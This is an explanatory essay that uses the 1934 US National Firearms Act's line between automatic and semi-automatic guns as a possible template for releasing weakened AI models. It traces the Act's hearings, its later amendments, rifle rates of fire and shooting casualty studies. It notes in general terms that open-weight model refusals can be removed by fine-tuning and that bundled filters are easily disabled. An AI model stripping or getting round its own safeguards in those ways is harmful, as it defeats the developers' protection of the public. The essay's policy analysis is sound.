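# Semi-automatic civilian guns under the US National Firearms Act as a precedent for releasing weakened AI models

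## What are automatic guns, semi-automatic guns and reduced AI models?

The National Firearms Act of 1934 is a US federal law on machine guns and a few other classes of weapon. *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), describes the original law as taxing the making and transfer of these weapons and requiring their registration. The Act does not cover most semi-automatic guns, including civilian versions of military rifles, which are based on the military design but fire only once for each pull of the trigger.

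Some AI developers now take an approach that looks similar. They give the public a version of a model with some dangerous capability removed or blocked, and keep a fuller version for themselves or approved users. Whether the gun law is a workable template for these releases depends on the details of both the law and the releases, and some of the terms are easy to misread.

### Automatic, semi-automatic and selective fire

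The word "automatic" is confusing because a gun can both reload and fire automatically. The shooter reloads a bolt-action rifle by hand, working the bolt to eject the spent cartridge and push in the next. A semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires only one bullet per trigger pull, so the shooter must release the trigger and pull it again to fire another. An automatic gun also reloads itself, but it keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger and the ammunition lasts.

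In the Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), which concerned an accessory for firing semi-automatic rifles faster, Justice Clarence Thomas drew the same contrast based on what the shooter does with the trigger. A machine gun can fire many shots each time the shooter engages the trigger, whereas a semi-automatic gun requires the shooter to release and re-engage the trigger before each new shot. Thomas added that machine guns ordinarily fire faster for this reason. However, speed is not part of the definition. Some shooters have learned to fire semi-automatic guns at rates close to those of some machine guns, and the guns are still classed as semi-automatic.

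A selective-fire gun has a switch that lets the user choose between semi-automatic and automatic fire. Some also have a burst setting, which fires a fixed number of rounds per trigger pull. Burst fire counts as automatic because one pull fires more than one shot. According to *Firearms* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, the standard service rifle in most armies is an automatic rifle, and many automatic rifles have such a switch. On the semi-automatic setting, a selective-fire rifle fires one shot per pull, as a civilian version does, but its owner can switch it to automatic fire.

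In everyday use, "machine gun" means a heavy weapon on a mount, often fed by a belt of ammunition. CRS lists this as one of five common types of automatic gun. The others are submachine guns, automatic shotguns, automatic rifles and machine pistols. Federal law classes all five as "machineguns", along with some objects that cannot fire.

### The legal definition of a machine gun

Section 5845(b) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the federal tax code, defines a machine gun as a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically, "without manual reloading" and "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers frames and receivers, conversion parts, and certain collections of parts.

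*Shoots* is the simplest of these criteria to test. An examiner loads the gun, pulls the trigger once and counts the shots. The section sets no minimum rate of fire, and its definition of a machine gun does not mention calibre, magazine size or military appearance.

The phrase *is designed to shoot* extends the class to guns that do not currently fire automatically, perhaps because they are broken. A firing test cannot identify these guns, so the examiner has to study how a gun is built and judge what it was designed to do.

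*Can be readily restored to shoot* concerns a gun that no longer fires automatically but that someone could return to automatic fire fairly quickly and easily. Section 5845 does not define "readily", whether by hours, dollars or tools. The verb "restored" may also matter, because the same section uses "may be readily converted" for one kind of "destructive device", a separate class that includes large-bore weapons. Restoring a thing ordinarily means returning it to an earlier condition, while converting it can mean turning it into something it never was. On that reading, "restored" fits an altered military gun better than a rifle that left the factory as a semi-automatic, and the words about design and conversion parts matter more for the factory rifle.

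The *frame or receiver* is the main structural piece of a gun and houses the other parts. The law treats a machine gun's frame or receiver as a machine gun, even without the other parts.

*Conversion parts* fall under the definition of a machine gun in two ways. A single part counts if it is "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. A combination of parts counts if it is designed and intended for that use, even if not "solely and exclusively." The definition covered only combinations until Congress added single parts in 1986. Such a part is called a conversion device, and CRS notes that owning one is illegal with limited exceptions. The definition also covers any set of parts from which a machine gun can be assembled, if one person possesses or controls them.

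An ordinary semi-automatic rifle is not a machine gun under the Act. It fits the Act's separate definition of a rifle, which fires "only a single projectile" for each pull of the trigger, and the Act covers rifles only when they are unusually short, for instance with a barrel under 16 inches. ATF's *National Firearms Act Definitions* warns that semi-automatic guns look so much like machine guns that the agency can give a correct opinion on a gun's legal class only after a comprehensive examination of the gun or its parts.

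The definition therefore covers both what a gun does now, which can be established by counting shots, and what a person could later make from a gun or its parts. "Readily restored" and the wording on parts cover the later possibility. Without them, a seller could take one piece out of a machine gun, sell the rest as an ordinary rifle and leave the buyer to put the piece back.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

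The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned from examples to produce text, images, computer code or other output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as networks of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. The final weights encode the model's abilities. Because nobody programmed these abilities one at a time, a developer who wants to remove one has no labelled component to take out.

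The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images for a model meant to help with medical scans. It can cost far less. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, excluding the earlier training.

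Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. Because the weights are data, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and change it, including by fine-tuning it to remove the refusals.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of what a developer can do about a model after release depends on where the weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's level of danger, lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor usage, limit how fast anyone sends requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. The developer can also add other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful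 requests before they reach the model. A fix made on the host's computers reaches every user at once. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, but the altered weights stay on the host's computers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer this term to the looser "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and training code. They see substantial benefits in publishing weights, since outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or firms can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. But they also call such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model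 at any time but can never close it again.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the host no longer controls that copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's help or knowledge. A developer may ship a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Websites that distribute models can also take them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

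Losing control of a copy does not give everyone the full capability. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models, those near the limit of current capability, to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Many other users will have neither the skill nor the desire to remove a safeguard.

### Reduced models

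A reduced model is a publicly released model whose developer has removed or blocked a capability, while a fuller version exists or could have existed. In June 2026, for example, the US developer Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that passed requests on certain topics, including cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, had some of those safeguards lifted.

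Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its weights stay on computers the company controls. The model can still help with a cyberattack, but separate AI systems screen users' requests to block that help. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on such screening. It has to weaken the model itself, either by leaving material out of the training or by training the finished model further, and the model has to stay weakened whatever people who obtain the weights do to it.

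### What a template would need

A rule that allows weakened versions to circulate but restricts the full ones needs a testable definition of a weakened version, a way to check that a version meets it, lasting removal of the restricted capability, and a remedy for when that removal fails.

A line is testable if two competent examiners given the same object reach the same answer. The number of shots per pull of the trigger nearly meets that standard, but "readily restored" is much further from meeting it. Many of the capabilities that worry AI developers come in degrees. A model may help an attacker slightly or greatly, so someone has to decide how much help is too much.

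A clear line between permitted and restricted products is of little use unless someone competent examines the product before it reaches buyers and sees more than the seller chooses to show. A gun's appearance is a poor guide to which side of the line it falls on, and looking at a model's weights doesn't help at all, because dangerous and harmless weights are both long lists of numbers.

How well the removal of a capability lasts depends on how much time, money, skill and equipment someone needs to restore it. Hardly any removal is absolute. A capable machinist can build an automatic gun without starting from a civilian rifle, and a rich enough organisation can train its own AI model. A removal is worth something if undoing it is about as hard as getting the capability another way, and very little if undoing it is far easier.

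If the removal of a capability turns out to be weak, copies already in circulation need a remedy. Police can seize a converted gun, and prosecutors can charge a person who has a conversion device even if no gun is found. The developer of a hosted model can patch or withdraw it the same day. Nobody can recall every copy of published weights, so protection for open-weight models depends almost entirely on the check before release and on how long the removal lasts.

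## What did the 1934 Act restrict, and why did semi-automatic guns stay outside it?

In spring 1934 the US Department of Justice asked Congress for a law against what Attorney General Homer Cummings called the armed underworld. Gangs were crossing state lines by car to escape local police, and Cummings estimated that at least 500,000 criminals were carrying deadly weapons or had them within reach. The department's bill, H.R. 9066, went to the House Committee on Ways and Means, which handles taxes. The committee's printed record, *National Firearms Act: Hearings* (1934), shows that the distinction between automatic and semi-automatic guns came from the president of the National Rifle Association (NRA), who was there to criticise the bill. The department had not set out to make that distinction.

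The Thompson submachine gun, or Tommy gun, worried lawmakers most. The historian Patrick Charles traces its part in the law in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Patrick J. Charles in Support of Petitioners* (2023), a filing in the *Cargill* case. Until the 1920s, machine guns were heavy and seldom on sale to the public. The Thompson weighed under ten pounds, and anyone could buy one. It was a selective-fire gun, with a switch between semi-automatic and automatic fire. According to press reports from 1920 and 1921, a shooter could empty a 100-round drum in a minute on the semi-automatic setting and in just over four seconds on the automatic one.

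### The twelve-shot bill

H.R. 9066 defined a machine gun as a weapon "designed to shoot automatically or semiautomatically twelve or more shots without reloading". The definition depended on how many shots the gun held, regardless of whether the shooter had to pull the trigger for each one. It would have covered a semi-automatic rifle with a twelve-round magazine but not a Thompson submachine gun with an eleven-round magazine. A recent law for the District of Columbia already used a nearly identical definition.

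Hatton Sumners, a Texas congressman, asked on the first day whether an unscrupulous manufacturer might simply cut the capacity to eleven. Cummings did not think so. He answered that only Colt made the submachine gun that gangsters used, and that Colt had been cooperative and would not try to evade the law that way. His answer relied on one company's good behaviour and left the weakness in the definition. Roy Woodruff of Michigan later pointed out that the magazine alone sets the number of shots and is very simple to change, which meant that a gun's legal class under the bill depended on an easily swapped part.

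### The test of one trigger function

Karl Frederick, the NRA's president, first objected to the definition of a machine gun. He called it "wholly inadequate and unsatisfactory" because it would leave out real machine guns that held fewer than twelve rounds. He proposed a definition that ignored capacity and covered any firearm that fires two or more shots automatically "by a single function of the trigger", without reloading by hand between shots.

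Samuel Hill of Washington noticed that this would bring in automatic guns with small magazines and drop semi-automatic guns, however many rounds they held. He asked why the definition had to mention the trigger. Frederick replied that the trigger was "the essence of a machine gun", and that without it the definition would cover ordinary repeating rifles and shotguns. Using the Army's standard semi-automatic pistol as his example, he argued that such a gun is much less effective than one that fires a stream of bullets on a single pull, but he gave no figure for the difference.

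Hill also asked whether someone could build a gun that needed more than one function of the trigger but still largely served the purpose of a machine gun. Frederick did not think so. The bump stock showed decades later that Hill was right to ask.

Charles finds the phrase in use before Frederick, in a Pennsylvania law of 1929 that covered any firearm that fires two or more shots at a single function of the trigger or firing device. A model state law used similar words in 1932, as did a Wisconsin law in 1933. Minnesota's 1933 law instead referred to "continuous trigger pressure" and expressly exempted semi-automatic sporting rifles that had not been altered to fire continuously. The NRA, which followed these bills closely, supported keeping machine guns out of private hands but opposed bills in North Dakota, Oregon and Texas that were worded loosely enough to cover its members' semi-automatic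 guns. Charles wrote his brief to persuade the Supreme Court that a rifle with a bump stock is a machine gun, and the Court decided otherwise. His history of the wording does not depend on that argument, and the hearings support it where the two overlap.

When the committee met again on May 14, the Justice Department's new draft contained Frederick's test. The draft still said "automatically or semiautomatically", but the word "semiautomatically" now had no effect, because a semi-automatic gun fires only one shot per function of the trigger.

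Semi-automatic guns stayed outside the law partly because of a technical judgement that they could do much less than machine guns, and partly because of who owned them. Hunters and target shooters used semi-automatic guns and had organisations to speak for them. Cummings had already left ordinary rifles and shotguns out of the first bill, telling the committee that there would "manifestly be a good deal of objection" to including them. Almost no one defended machine guns. The NRA, the American Legion and the American Game Association all told the committee that they favoured controlling them. So did W. B. Ryan, president of Auto-Ordnance, the company behind the Thompson, who called the bill desirable.

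### Why pistols and revolvers dropped out

The department wanted handguns in the law as much as machine guns. H.R. 9066 covered every pistol and revolver, and proposed a tax of $1 on each handgun transfer and $200 on each machine gun transfer. A buyer would have had to supply fingerprints and a photograph.

This part of the bill drew most of the opposition. Claude Fuller of Arkansas predicted "an awful revolt" among private citizens. Frederick argued that people on farms and in small towns, far from any police force, most needed pistols for self-defence. He also said the proposed $200 annual tax on dealers would put 95 percent of them out of business. John Thomas Taylor of the American Legion feared a repeat of the Volstead Act, the law that had enforced Prohibition, with smugglers supplying the criminals and the burden falling on everyone else. Seth Gordon of the American Game Association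 claimed to speak for six million sportsmen and wanted the bill to cover only machine guns.

The department's May draft exempted small-calibre target pistols, at the NRA's request, and dropped the photograph requirement, but Assistant Attorney General Joseph Keenan still defended fingerprinting the buyers of other handguns as a small contribution to public safety. According to Charles, the NRA then persuaded the committee to shelve H.R. 9066 in favour of H.R. 9741, which sportsmen could accept. The committee's chairman introduced the new bill on May 28, both houses passed it in mid-June, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 26, 1934. A later report by the Senate Committee on Finance, *Amendment to National Firearms Act*, describes the Act as covering machine guns, silencers, sawed-off shotguns and rifles, and concealable firearms "other than pistols and revolvers".

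The first bill covered short shotguns as well as pistols because criminals could hide them. Short rifles were added after Harold Knutson of Minnesota, anxious to protect his deer-hunting constituents, suggested including rifles with barrels under 18 inches, and Cummings had no objection. Congress later dropped pistols from the bill but kept the short rifles and shotguns. As a result, a person could buy a revolver without any federal tax stamp or registration under the Act, while a rifle sawn down to nearer a revolver's size fell under the same $200 tax as a Thompson submachine gun. This makes it hard to read the Act as a considered ranking of weapons by danger. The machine gun definition is easier to defend on principle, though it too passed because the owners of semi-automatic guns did not object to it.

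### A tax and a register

The Act did not ban machine guns. Cummings thought no private person should have one, and Knutson asked why the bill should then allow their sale to anyone outside government. Cummings mentioned banks that might want them for protection. Sumners suggested that a revenue measure has to leave some sales possible, at least in theory, to have anything to tax, and Cummings replied, "That is the answer exactly."

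Congress has no general police power, so the department had to base the bill on a power that the Constitution does grant. Cummings told David Lewis of Maryland that an outright ban on owning a machine gun might raise a constitutional question, whereas a tax, with criminal penalties for lacking proof of payment, was "easily within the law". The first bill relied on the powers to tax and to regulate interstate commerce, while the May draft relied entirely on the power to tax.

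Cummings suggested a $200 tax on machine guns. When Jere Cooper of Tennessee asked what one cost, Cummings said about $200 and agreed that the tax would be about 100 percent of the price. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*, $200 in 1934 was worth a little under $5,000 in 2025 money. Congress never raised the tax for machine guns, so inflation has removed most of the deterrent.

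Nobody at the hearings claimed that the main purpose of the tax was to raise revenue. Cummings expected all the taxes in the first bill to bring in about $100,000 a year. Woodruff asked Keenan whether the tax was there to let Congress take control of the situation constitutionally, and Keenan answered "frankly; yes". Keenan also agreed that a $10 tax would be as constitutionally safe as a $200 tax.

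The more important measure was the register, which was to record each gun's number, its owner and the tax paid whenever it changed hands. Neither Keenan nor Cummings expected gangsters to comply, and Cummings saw that as the useful part. Police who caught a man with a machine gun would only need to ask for his papers. If he had none, prosecutors could convict him without proving a robbery or a murder, and without "an elaborate trial".

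Owners were unsure at first what they had to register. A US marshal in Minnesota wrote that "ordinary manual loading or autoloading" guns did not count, and in September 1934 the Internal Revenue Bulletin applied this reading nationwide. Charles reports that the register held 11,413 machine guns by the end of October 1935, about three-quarters of them Thompsons. By 1941 it held 158,532, an increase Charles attributes to wartime production.

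### A boundary that makers later built up to

Semi-automatic pistols, rifles and shotguns were already on the market in 1934, and the committee considered whether a law aimed at the Thompson would catch them by accident. Frederick's definition made sure that it did not. The Act defined only the weapons it taxed. Congress did not create a civilian gun by removing automatic fire from the military rifle, and it asked no manufacturer to remove anything. It also set no standard for how difficult a semi-automatic gun should be to convert.

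The semi-automatic versions of modern military rifles came decades later, from companies that could read the Act's definition of a machine gun and design a product to fall just outside it. A developer that weakens an AI model before release is in the same position, deciding for itself how to stay on the permitted side. The 1934 Act is a precedent for drawing the line between restricted and permitted products, but a much weaker one for telling a maker how thoroughly to remove a capability, because Congress had not yet considered that problem.

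### The changes of 1968 and 1986

The original definition of a machine gun covered a weapon that shoots automatically or is designed to. It did not mention disabled guns that could be repaired, and there were many of these after the Second World War. Soldiers had sent home captured automatic weapons, and the tax authorities offered to disable them for free if their owners did not want to register them. Between 1947 and 1951, according to Charles, officials inspected more than 100,000 trophy firearms and registered over 15,000 as machine guns.

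Congress rewrote the definition of a machine gun in the Gun Control Act of 1968. It dropped the word "semiautomatically", which had had no effect, and added guns that can be "readily restored" to automatic fire. It also added the frame or receiver of a machine gun, and combinations of parts for converting a gun or assembling a machine gun. The new wording dealt with disabled guns and guns sold in pieces, whether or not Congress had the war trophies in mind. From then on, a maker who altered a machine gun to prevent automatic fire had to consider how easily a buyer could undo the change, as well as how the gun fired when it left the factory.

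The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 added single conversion parts to the definition of a machine gun and made it a crime for a civilian to possess or receive a machine gun that was not already lawfully held when the law took effect on May 19, 1986. The ban is in section 922(o) of the federal criminal code, outside the National Firearms Act. The law firm Wiley, in *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (2026), describes the exceptions as limited; the main one is for government bodies and people acting under their authority.

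The 1986 law closed the civilian register to new machine guns. Since 1934, federal law had taxed and registered civilian machine guns but had not banned new ones. A private buyer can still acquire an older registered gun by paying the tax and getting approval, where state law allows it, but the stock cannot grow, and it shrinks whenever a gun is destroyed or handed to the police. A manufacturer with a new automatic design can now sell it to governments, or build a semi-automatic version for everybody else.

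Closing a register in this way depends on being able to tell old guns from new ones. Each lawful machine gun is numbered and dated, and making another takes materials and a workshop. A list of the copies of a model's weights on a given day would be little use, because anyone with a copy could make an identical one the next day.

### The Act in December 2026

The decision to base the Act on a tax led to a legal challenge in 2025. That July, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, which cut the making and transfer tax to zero for silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and a mixed class of concealable devices called "any other weapons". It left the $200 tax on machine guns and destructive devices. Firearms trade groups and gun businesses sued on the day President Donald Trump signed the bill, and Texas and 14 other states joined them. They argued that a registration scheme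 based on the power to tax could not continue without the tax.

US District Judge James Wesley Hendrix agreed on August 5, 2026, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Limits on certain firearms, silencers lifted for now in Texas*. Hendrix wrote that the government could not justify the rules by citing another power that Congress had never invoked, and that any repair "must come from Congress, not this Court". In 1934, Keenan had assured the committee that a $10 tax would work as well as a $200 one. He may have been right under Hendrix's reasoning, but under that reasoning a $0 tax cannot support the rules.

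The ruling took effect on August 13, after the Justice Department let the deadline for an emergency appeal pass. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) explains that it protected only the plaintiffs, who included the gun rights groups that sued and their members in the states involved.

The department widened its effect on October 9 by announcing that it would not appeal and would stop enforcing the same provisions against anyone. Durkin Richer's Associated Press report, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026), notes an exception for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process. Buyers everywhere must still fill in the standard purchase form and pass a background check. The president of Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that supports gun restrictions, accused ATF's director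 of picking and choosing which federal gun laws to enforce.

For people outside the lawsuit, the change depends on a policy that a later Attorney General could reverse. Congress has not repealed the registration provisions, and ATF's announcement (2026) attributes the nationwide policy to the department's enforcement discretion. The controls failed because of the legal power Congress had based them on, and no court had to find that silencers or short rifles were less dangerous than Congress once believed. Any scheme that relies on a power meant for one purpose to regulate something else runs the same risk.

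Machine guns are still subject to the $200 tax, so Hendrix's argument does not apply to them, and ATF states that the Act's requirements "apply in full". A private owner of a machine gun registered before the 1986 cut-off still needs federal approval to transfer it, and the new owner must still appear on the register. The 1986 ban on newer machine guns does not depend on the tax. In May 2026, ATF proposed to simplify how licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers handle post-1986 machine guns, but the proposal would not reopen the register to private buyers.

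## What did the civilian rifle lose, and what did it keep?

The AR-15 is a semi-automatic civilian rifle built on the same design as the M16, which became the US military's standard rifle in the 1960s. Many companies now make AR-15s, and a typical one keeps the M16's small, fast cartridge and detachable magazine but lacks its automatic setting.

Removing automatic fire does not change a rifle's barrel, bullet or sights. Civilian rifles vary in barrel length and calibre, but one with the same barrel, bullet and sights as a military rifle shoots as far and as accurately as the military rifle does on its semi-automatic setting. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Perform Weapons Handling Procedures with a Service Rifle*, a training handout, lists the M16A4's maximum effective range against a single target as 550 metres. The M4, a shorter and lighter version, reaches 500.

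### How much faster the M16 fires

Armies publish several rates of fire for the same rifle, and the gap between the M16 and its civilian version depends heavily on which rate is compared.

The highest figure is the cyclic rate, the speed at which the mechanism runs while the trigger is held and the ammunition lasts. The Marine Corps puts it at about 800 rounds a minute for both the M16A4 and the M4, but neither rifle can sustain that speed because both stop after a three-round burst. The M4A1 is fully automatic, so it can keep firing until the magazine is empty. An Army technical manual, *TM 9-1005-319-10*, gives it a cyclic rate of 700 to 970 rounds a minute, enough to empty a 30-round magazine in roughly two seconds.

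The maximum effective rate is much lower, because the shooter has to aim and change magazines. For the M16A4 and M4 it is 45 rounds a minute on the semi-automatic setting and 90 in bursts. The U.S. Air Force's *Airman's Manual* (2019) gives the same two figures for the older M16A2. Both services also list a sustained rate of 12 to 15 rounds a minute, which a shooter can keep up without overheating the rifle.

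An AR-15's rate of fire depends on its owner's trigger finger, so the closest official substitute is the M16's semi-automatic figure. By that figure, the civilian rifle is about 18 times slower than the M16's cyclic rate and half as fast as its effective rate in bursts, but no slower over a long period. The comparison with the cyclic rate exaggerates the difference because it compares a machine's speed with a person's.

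A semi-automatic rifle can also fire faster than 45 rounds a minute. The Department of the Treasury's *Study on the Sporting Suitability of Modified Semiautomatic Assault Rifles* (1998) recounts the 1989 attack on a schoolyard in Stockton, California, in which a gunman with a semi-automatic copy of the AK-47 fired 106 rounds in less than two minutes, or more than 53 a minute. His magazines held 75 rounds, so he needed to change them only once. He killed five children and injured 29 other people.

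### How soldiers use the automatic setting

Soldiers learn to shoot mostly one round at a time. The U.S. Army's *Rifle Marksmanship M16A1, M16A2/3, M16A4, and M4 Carbine* (2003), a manual the Army has since replaced, divides training into five phases. The first three run from handling the rifle to the qualification test and list 53 hours of lessons, with none set aside for burst fire. Burst fire comes in the fourth phase, as one of ten advanced topics that also include moving targets and shooting at night.

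The Army's 2016 replacement keeps this emphasis. In a passage quoted in Everyday Marksman's *Resource Review*, it bases the M4's rate of fire on how fast a soldier can find and accurately hit the enemy, not "on how fast the Soldier can pull the trigger".

Military practice therefore suggests that the civilian rifle kept most of what makes the M16 useful to a rifleman. Military practice is a less reliable guide to how much automatic fire matters in crime. A soldier often shoots at one person behind cover, and aimed single shots suit that task. Someone firing into a packed crowd hardly has to aim, so the extra speed of automatic fire probably matters much more. Removing it from civilian rifles makes the worst attacks of that kind harder.

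### A second test for imported rifles

The federal government examined which features these rifles had kept when it reviewed imports in 1989 and 1998. The Gun Control Act of 1968 lets an importer bring in a gun of this kind only if it falls outside the classes that the National Firearms Act covers, which include machine guns, and is of a type generally recognised as "particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes".

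After the Stockton shooting, ATF suspended imports of rifles that looked military, took large magazines and were semi-automatic versions of machine guns. The suspension covered applications and permits to import more than 700,000 rifles, over seven times the number of such rifles imported the year before, according to a fact sheet from ATF (1989). In July 1989 the agency made the ban permanent for 43 models, including versions of the AK-47 and the Uzi. It still allowed imports of several small-calibre rifles that looked military, and of the Valmet Hunter, which had an AK-47 mechanism but was otherwise much more like a traditional hunting gun.

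None of the barred rifles counted as a machine gun. The Department of the Treasury, then ATF's parent department, later summarised the decision by saying that the rifles were "no longer machineguns" but still had a military configuration "designed for killing and disabling the enemy". ATF identified that configuration by eight features, none of which makes a rifle fire automatically: a detachable magazine, a folding or telescoping stock, a separate pistol grip, a bayonet fitting, a flash suppressor, a bipod, a grenade launcher and night sights.

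An examiner can apply the 1934 test by firing a gun and counting the shots per pull of the trigger, but the sporting test requires evidence other than the gun itself to show what a type of rifle is suitable for. For the 1998 review, the department surveyed hunting guides, magazine editors, shooting clubs, state game commissions and police forces. Of the 198 guides who replied, 152 had seen no client use one of the rifles under review in the past two seasons. The rifles were more accepted in target shooting, where 18 of 31 competitive groups allowed them in all their events.

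The answer also depended on how broadly the department defined sport. It accepted hunting and organised target shooting, but was not convinced by "practical shooting", a timed contest with several targets in which these rifles were popular, because the contest seemed too close to police and combat training.

Under the sporting test, a gun's status can change while the gun stays the same. In *Gun South, Inc. v. Brady* (1989), an importer argued that ATF could not suspend imports of a rifle it had already approved, since nothing about the rifle had changed. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the agency had to consider how people used a gun as well as how it was built. The trigger test doesn't allow that kind of reassessment. But it applies to every gun in the country, while the sporting test applies only to imports, so an American factory could keep making a rifle that a foreign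 competitor could not ship in.

In the 1989 decision, ATF treated a detachable magazine as a military feature but did not bar rifles for that feature alone. Manufacturers removed the other seven features and kept the magazine, and ATF approved the altered rifles. Between 1991 and 1997, importers brought in 425,114 altered rifles that could still take large magazines made for military rifles.

The 1998 review closed this gap by also disqualifying rifles that could take such a magazine. The department also decided that a military appearance alone did not make a rifle less suitable for sport, and that the magazine mattered most for crime. The 1989 checklist had therefore led manufacturers to remove bayonet fittings and pistol grips but keep the part that the government later considered most dangerous.

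### Shootings with and without semi-automatic rifles

*Lethality of civilian active shooter incidents with and without semiautomatic rifles* (De Jager, Goralnick and colleagues, 2018), a peer-reviewed letter in a medical journal, compared casualties in 248 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2017. Of these, 61 involved a semi-automatic rifle. Those attacks wounded an average of 5.48 people, against 3.02 in the others, according to HealthDay's *More hurt, killed in shootings with semiautomatic rifles* (2018). Scientific American gives the average deaths as about four against two. After adjusting for the place, the year and the presence of other guns, the researchers found 97 percent more deaths in the attacks with semi-automatic rifles, Inverse reported.

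About 44 percent of the people shot died, whichever kind of gun the attacker had. Attackers with rifles killed more people because they shot more people.

The researchers left out two attacks, according to Bend Bulletin's *Active shooters are twice as deadly when a semiautomatic weapon is involved*. They excluded San Bernardino in 2015 because it had two attackers, and Las Vegas in 2017 because it was so deadly that it would have distorted the averages. The Las Vegas gunman had fitted his rifles with bump stocks, which speed up semi-automatic fire, so leaving him out also keeps the comparison closer to unmodified rifles.

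NSSF's *Striking Discovery* (2018), a reply from the gun industry's trade association, dismissed the letter as an opinion piece "thinly disguised as research" and objected that it described the 1994–2004 federal assault weapons ban as covering all semi-automatic rifles. NSSF was right about the ban, which applied to named models and to guns with certain combinations of features, but the letter's error does not affect the casualty counts.

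A more serious problem is that attackers choose their guns. Someone who plans to kill many people may pick a rifle for that reason, and might have killed more people than average with a pistol too. Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed in Publicly Targeted Fatal Mass Shooting Events*, found signs of this in 184 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. They compared attacks where an assault weapon was present with attacks where none was, defining an assault weapon as a semi-automatic gun that takes a detachable magazine and has at least one other military feature. Attackers with an assault weapon were less often complete beginners with firearms, and 82 percent of them brought several guns, compared with 40 percent of the other attackers.

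Among attacks with at least four deaths, the median number killed was six with an assault weapon and five without. The median number injured was six with an assault weapon and two without. Barnard and colleagues call the association slight. Their data record which guns were present but not which gun hit each victim, and only 13 of the attacks involved assault weapons alone. Excluding attacks with fewer than four deaths also hides any tendency for attacks with other guns to fall below that threshold.

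Some earlier research instead finds handgun attacks more lethal. de Jager, Mccarty and colleagues (2019), in *US civilian active shooter incidents involving a semiautomatic rifle are more lethal*, disputed one such study. The two sides may disagree partly because they count different things, since a handgun attack can kill a larger proportion of the people it hits but hit fewer people.

The evidence makes it likely that attacks with semi-automatic rifles injure more people than attacks with other guns, but it is somewhat less certain that the rifle itself is the cause. These comparisons cannot show how much harm the 1934 line between automatic and semi-automatic guns prevents, because they compare semi-automatic rifles with other guns that civilians can buy, mainly handguns, most of which are also semi-automatic. Any effect comes from what the civilian rifle kept, such as its cartridge and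 magazine, or from the person who chose it.

### Rifles as a share of gun homicides

Opponents of further restrictions reply that rifles play a small part in gun crime, and the figures support them. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention*, which draws on a national database of violent deaths from 2003 to 2017, found that rifles and shotguns together accounted for 8 percent of single-victim gun homicides, so semi-automatic rifles alone must account for less. Fewer than a third of the single-victim cases had records of the type of gun and how it worked, and the percentage covers only those. Public mass shootings make up under 1 percent of the roughly 20,000 gun homicides a year, according to *Public Mass Shootings*, an analysis of the 1994 ban.

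But rifles and shotguns account for a larger share of homicides with more victims. In the same database, they account for 11 percent of homicides with multiple victims and 20 percent of mass homicides. A government that wants to reduce total gun deaths has good reason to concentrate on handguns, but it has more reason to look at rifles if it wants to prevent the worst single attacks. AI developers who hold back a dangerous capability are usually worried about rare, severe events, so a low share of everyday misuse would not be enough to reassure them.

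The total harm also depends on how many rifles are in circulation, which is hard to establish. The 1934 Act's register doesn't cover ordinary semi-automatic rifles, so there is no federal count of them to compare with the count of machine guns. Import records cover only part of the supply, but that part was large. When the government suspended imports for the second review, in November 1997, importers had applied to bring in a million more of the altered rifles and held permits for nearly 600,000 others. American factories were also making their own versions. A permitted product can spread much more widely than the restricted one, so the total harm can be large even if each copy is only modestly dangerous.

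Removing automatic fire reduced one danger, but the rifle's other dangers still had to be assessed separately. Likewise, an AI developer that blocks a model's help with cyberattacks needs separate tests to learn whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or run a large fraud. The developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. An AR-15 seems restrained beside an M16, but much less so beside a hunting rifle that holds five rounds. If a developer compares its public model only with the fuller version it kept back, the public model will look safe even when it is much more dangerous than anything people could get before.

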